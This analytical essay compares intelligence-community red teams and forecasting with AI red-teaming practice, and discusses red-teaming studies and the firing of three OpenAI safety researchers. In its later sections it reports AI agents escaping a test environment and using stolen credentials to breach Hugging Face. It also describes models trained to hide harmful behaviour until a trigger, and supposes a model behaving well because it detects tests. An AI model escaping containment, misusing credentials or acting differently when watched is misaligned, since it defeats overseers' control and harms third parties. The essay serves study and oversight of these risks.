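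This is weaker support than it sounds, because a paper built around alternative scenarios will, almost by definition, discuss more outcomes than one that isn't. Artner and colleagues found the clearest advantage on the official standard for whether a paper "incorporates alternative analysis", which is close to a measure of whether the analysts used the technique. They did not check whether the papers were right, and they present the study as a pilot for a larger one.

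The few experiments they review have mixed results. In 2000 Robert Folker reported two controlled experiments with military intelligence analysts. Structured hypothesis testing made the analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other. In 2004 researchers at the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The method reduced people's tendency to see what they expected, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a 2019 experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel in which the same method may have made analysts slightly less accurate.

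The evidence on devil's advocacy is worse. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies found that it does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in the view they already held. One of those studies, by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. After hearing a staged objection, a group may feel it has considered the other side. These findings raise doubts about the Red Cell's work but don't settle whether it helped, because its analysts mostly chose their own subjects and could write what they believed.

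Scenarios are closer to what the Red Cell did. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which working through scenarios made experts' predictions less accurate. After imagining a future in detail, the experts found it more likely, and they did this for so many futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent.

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard textbook on the techniques, reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might have to face, not to predict. Artner and colleagues make a similar point using the example of football scouts, who help a coach beat the other team rather than forecast the score.

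The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A memo on what to do if Saddam accepted exile could have been worth writing even if he was never likely to go. But officials who read a vivid scenario still have to decide how much money and attention to give it, and nothing protects them from the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. If the goal is better preparation, someone also has to measure it, and none of the studies that Artner and colleagues review did.

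### The turn to keeping score

Heuer told a committee of the National Research Council in December 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or money to test the techniques systematically. In its 2011 report, *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow*, the committee, which included Tetlock, urged the agencies to evaluate their methods scientifically and to express uncertainty in numbers.

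In the same year, IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams competed on questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability and some to work in teams, to see what helped. Each year they moved the most accurate 2 percent into elite groups of "superforecasters". They combined the forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records, then pushed the average closer to 0 or 100 percent because each person usually holds only part of the evidence.

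In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project's training course took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. This evidence is far stronger than any for red teams, but it concerns short-term questions with clear answers, and the project's main comparisons did not include a red team.

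The tournaments apparently did not grow out of alternative analysis, although the failure over Iraq's weapons encouraged both. Tetlock, who complained that nobody kept score of experts' predictions, had been scoring them himself for about two decades before IARPA funded the work. Red Cell memos and tournament forecasts respond to the Iraq failure in almost opposite ways. The memos give officials more possibilities to consider without estimating how likely each one is, while the forecasts assign specific probabilities, but only to events somebody has thought to ask about.

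In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Tetlock argue that the designers of these techniques treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. Analysts can also be underconfident, and a method that always pushes them towards doubt will make that worse. The same problem applies to a standing red team, which helps when the consensus is too confident but hurts when it is already too cautious, as the 50-50 estimate on Abbottabad arguably was. Chang and his colleagues also warn that splitting a judgment into many steps gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent.

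Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two approaches in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, *A Better Crystal Ball*. Planners first write scenarios for the distant future. They then look for nearer events that would be more likely in one scenario than in the others, and forecasters estimate the probability of each event. As these events happen or fail to happen, the planners learn which scenario is becoming more likely, and the forecasters build a track record.

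The Red Cell could have done this with its exile memo by asking whether Saddam would move his family abroad by a certain date, or whether a named country would publicly offer him a home. The memo would have been just as imaginative, and readers could have checked its forecasts against events. The proposal is sensible, but it is hard to choose early events that distinguish between the possible futures, and a good score on the small questions doesn't prove that they were well chosen.

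### Technological surprise

In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how fast AI would improve. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off than the AI experts. The superforecasters gave a chance of about 2 percent that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave about 9 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level.

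That doesn't overturn the results of IARPA's tournament. The AI questions all concern one fast-moving technology, so errors on them tend to occur together, and the whole set is closer to a single event than to hundreds. But it does show that averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. A dissenter could have helped here only by arguing that progress would be faster. One who argued that AI was overhyped would have made the forecasts worse, while seeming just as independent.

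Maria Langan Riekhof, one of the former officials who defended the Red Cell in The Cipher Brief, recommends more contrarian work to deal with technological surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, recommends scenario exercises and red teams of scientists and engineers who work out what they would build under a rival's constraints. Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers, and cite Zenko's account of the Red Cell as a precedent. They don't test whether any of this reduces surprise, and they don't ask the devil's advocate to give probabilities.

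Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example is DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese AI model that shocked officials in Washington in 2025. American officials had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, and outside observers had assumed that progress always required the most advanced chips. A devil's advocate might have challenged both assumptions. But by their own account, most AI researchers were not shocked, because the signs were in published papers and patents. The officials were surprised because they seldom talked to the people reading those papers and patents.

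## What does AI red-teaming owe to intelligence analysis?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. The people who brought the practice into AI development mostly cited computer security, and nothing in the early texts suggests that they had the CIA in mind. The practice does share a name and some Cold War predecessors with the CIA's Red Cell.

### Where AI developers got the idea

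*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) called red-teaming "a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice". It described security experts or an organisation's own members attacking the organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. It also asked what lessons the history of such exercises held, but its bibliography does not include Zenko's *Red Team*, a natural source published just over two years earlier.

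Two years later, many of the same people wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort" to uncover "flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system". The definition proved influential. The paper's example was computer security, and its sources on red-teaming were a Microsoft guide to threats against AI systems and a talk called "Don't Red Team AI Like a Chump". None of its 238 references is to Zenko or to anything on the Red Cell.

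President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" aimed at "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This is so close to the 2020 report's wording that the drafters probably worked from that report or from a text based on it. However, they replaced "a plan, organization, or technical system" with "an AI system". Central Command's red team, which challenged war plans, would have met the 2020 definition but not the order's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition remained in use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI quote it in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and date the company's use of outside red-teamers to the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2.

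Anthropic's researchers drew on other precedents. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues compare their work most closely to two earlier projects in which paid volunteers provoked chatbots into offensive replies. They also discuss a long line of research on inputs that make language software fail. When they were unsure from the literature how to proceed, they interviewed specialists in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms, mainly to help protect their testers from distressing material.

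Zenko and the Red Cell appear later, in histories of the practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites Zenko on red-teaming's roots in warfare and religion. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) names the Red Cell in a passage about how cybersecurity testing grew after September 2001, an odd context because the Red Cell wrote memos. Majumdar and colleagues also report that the National Security Agency was using red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s, long before the Red Cell existed.

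AI red-teaming and the Red Cell appear to share a distant common origin. Someone who knew the CIA's work may have influenced an AI company in conversation, but these documents contain no record of it.

### How an exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise normally starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack or misuse the system, what they could do and what harm would follow. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), Microsoft's team uses one to guide its work, then imitates real attacks on the whole product, not just the model inside it. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers write down more before they begin, including the exact version of the model, the safeguards already in place and how much risk they are willing to accept.

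The organisers then choose testers, which may be experts in subjects such as medicine or national security, a large group of paid volunteers, or other AI models that generate attacks automatically. Some companies and conferences also invite the public, which *Reality Check* (2025) describes as a way to cover more risks than experts would alone.

Ganguli and colleagues published an unusually full account of their red-teaming. They recruited 324 Americans through two online job platforms and asked them to get an AI assistant to say something harmful in open-ended conversations. They randomly assigned each tester to one of several versions of the assistant, without saying which. After every message, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 (none) to 4.

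The researchers used those choices between replies to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. One version of the assistant wrote 16 replies each time and kept only the two with the best scores. For another version, the researchers used the scores as rewards in further training, so that the assistant learned to write harmless replies.

The testers made 38,961 attacks. The version that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack, though it often stayed harmless by avoiding the question. The version with further training became harder to attack as the researchers made it larger, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other versions showed no such trend. In the researchers' earlier study, which used a fixed set of test questions, showing the model sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant made it much safer, but this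 did not help significantly against live attackers.

This is a vulnerability probe, like the tests of airport screeners. It counts successes and can show that a safeguard doesn't work. The count is less reliable than the airport one, though, because about 50 of the testers made some 80 percent of the attacks. The results therefore depend heavily on the ideas of a few persistent people.

Success is also harder to judge in AI red-teaming. A gun either gets past the screener or it doesn't, but people disagree about which replies are harmful, and Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues sorted by type of harm, 69 tested only for harms that people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 tested only for harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private data. Researchers were still working on the problem in November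 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* examined it.

### What alternative analysis would examine

Suppose a company argues that its model is safe enough to release because it passed its tests and a monitoring system will catch any misbehaviour the tests missed. Engineers call a structured argument like this a safety case. A vulnerability probe would attack the model and the monitor. Someone writing in the style of the Red Cell would instead imagine that, a year later, the release had gone badly wrong, and work out how that could have happened.

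The model may have behaved well in the tests because it could tell they were tests. The monitor may have raised an alarm at night, when nobody on duty had the authority to shut the model down. Or a rival may have launched first, and managers cut the testing from two months to two weeks. The first possibility suggests a new experiment. The other two concern the company's plans and staff, and chatting with the model would not reveal them.

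Anyone who tests a dangerous system relies on the test environment to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. A contrarian memo could have started from the assumption that the agents would escape. A vulnerability probe could also have exposed the weakness, but only if somebody had thought to probe the test environment.

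### The case against current practice

Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to do much more of this. They argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. They propose that red teams question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who benefits, and what the system must never do. Near the end, it would ask what happens to stored data and to people who still depend on the old system. The team would include lawyers, managers and ethicists as well as engineers.

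The history is the weakest part of Majumdar and colleagues' argument. They trace red-teaming to Prussian war games, and their account of computer security includes decades of teams whose job was to break in. Red-teaming has therefore meant probing for weaknesses for at least as long as it has meant questioning assumptions, so AI developers who use the term in the first sense haven't abandoned its original purpose. The proposal could still be good, but Majumdar and colleagues offer no experiment or case in which a company tried all seven stages, and they admit that the coordination would be difficult.

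Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly documented red-teaming exercises on systems including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exercises differed in almost every respect. Some experts had six or seven months, while paid volunteers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whatever was easiest to break. The organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

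That last finding is weak evidence because it rests on only six cases. Feffer and colleagues looked for public reports, and a company that shelves a model has little reason to publish one. A company can also reasonably release a model after fixing a problem, but the companies gave so few details of their repairs that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection that protects little. Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, similarly point out that companies advertise their red-teaming to reassure the public and investors.

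Red-teaming practices also seem unsettled inside companies. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming at organisations that build generative AI, lists unclear procedures and poor collaboration between red-teamers, subject experts and users among the unresolved problems.

### The case for narrow tests

Feffer and colleagues found that, in all six of their cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. No one has shown as good a result for the Red Cell's memos. The red-teaming in these cases was the narrow kind that Majumdar and colleagues criticise.

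Narrow tests are also easy to repeat and score, unlike a broad question such as "does this problem need AI?" Developers update their models often, and fixing one fault can bring back another. A team that has kept its old attacks can rerun them after each update and count how many now succeed. Ganguli and colleagues released all of their attacks so that other researchers could use them.

The danger is that developers will train a model to pass the list. A model can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one, much as the sample conversations worked against fixed questions but failed against people. A developer therefore needs to bring in new attackers as well as rerun old attacks, though neither tests whether its release plan makes sense.

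Part of this dispute is about what "red-teaming" should mean. Majumdar and colleagues agree that developers should automate much of the testing now called red-teaming, but they don't want companies to stop there. A company could call these tests "security testing" and give the wider questions to a different group. That might be clearer, since an engineer who is good at breaking chatbots has no special talent for finding the weak point in a business plan.

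### Challengers inside AI companies

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024, comes closer to the wider role. It looks for possible failures in the company's methods for making models behave well and in its tests of whether they do. Shortly before the announcement, Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to hide a harmful behaviour until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove it. The experiment undermined the assumption, which a developer might make in a safety case, that a model that behaves well after training no longer has harmful behaviours.

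Anthropic's team resembles the Red Cell in some ways, although this is no evidence that Anthropic copied the CIA. Both groups exist to challenge what their colleagues believe, and both depend on the approval of the people in charge. But the Red Cell's first members were deliberately not experts on terrorism, while Anthropic's team specialises in the subject it criticises. The Red Cell wrote speculative memos about the outside world, whereas Anthropic's team runs experiments on the company's own methods, and in that respect is more like Central Command's red team.

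Experiments have an advantage over memos because a manager will find it harder to dismiss a model that visibly misbehaves. But a team that relies on experiments may neglect questions it can't test in a laboratory, such as what the company will do when a competitor is about to overtake it.

An inside team also has a conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues warn that internal red-teamers may never recommend blocking a release, because they work for the company that wants to sell the product. Outsiders are freer to make that recommendation but usually can't enforce it. The obvious remedy is for insiders and outsiders to work together, which requires employees who can speak frankly to people outside the company.

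### The dismissals at OpenAI

That is roughly what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026, at least by one side's account. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

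OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but it gave no further details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he received no fuller explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers state that he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the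 dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

The public can't tell from this which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone may break a real rule about confidential information while doing a job that requires sharing some of it. The reports don't describe the three as a red team, but the case matters to anyone who wants one, because a would-be critic inside an AI company will look at how it ended and may decide to keep quiet.

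Tenet protected the Red Cell by telling its members to annoy senior analysts. This protection covered what they wrote for readers inside the government. It did not let them share secrets with outsiders, which no intelligence agency would have allowed. AI companies also have secrets, some of which would help criminals or competitors. Brundage and colleagues accepted this in 2020 when they proposed giving outside auditors privileged access under secure conditions. They also wrote that employees need safe channels for raising concerns, and that managers must take those concerns seriously.

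A safe channel for staff who deal with an outside evaluator would need written rules, agreed in advance, on what they may share and whom to ask when unsure. If the company later suspects a breach, the managers whose work the employee was criticising should not run the investigation. The company could still dismiss someone who leaked its secrets. These protections would also help an honest employer, since OpenAI's account would be easier to believe if an independent investigator had confirmed it.
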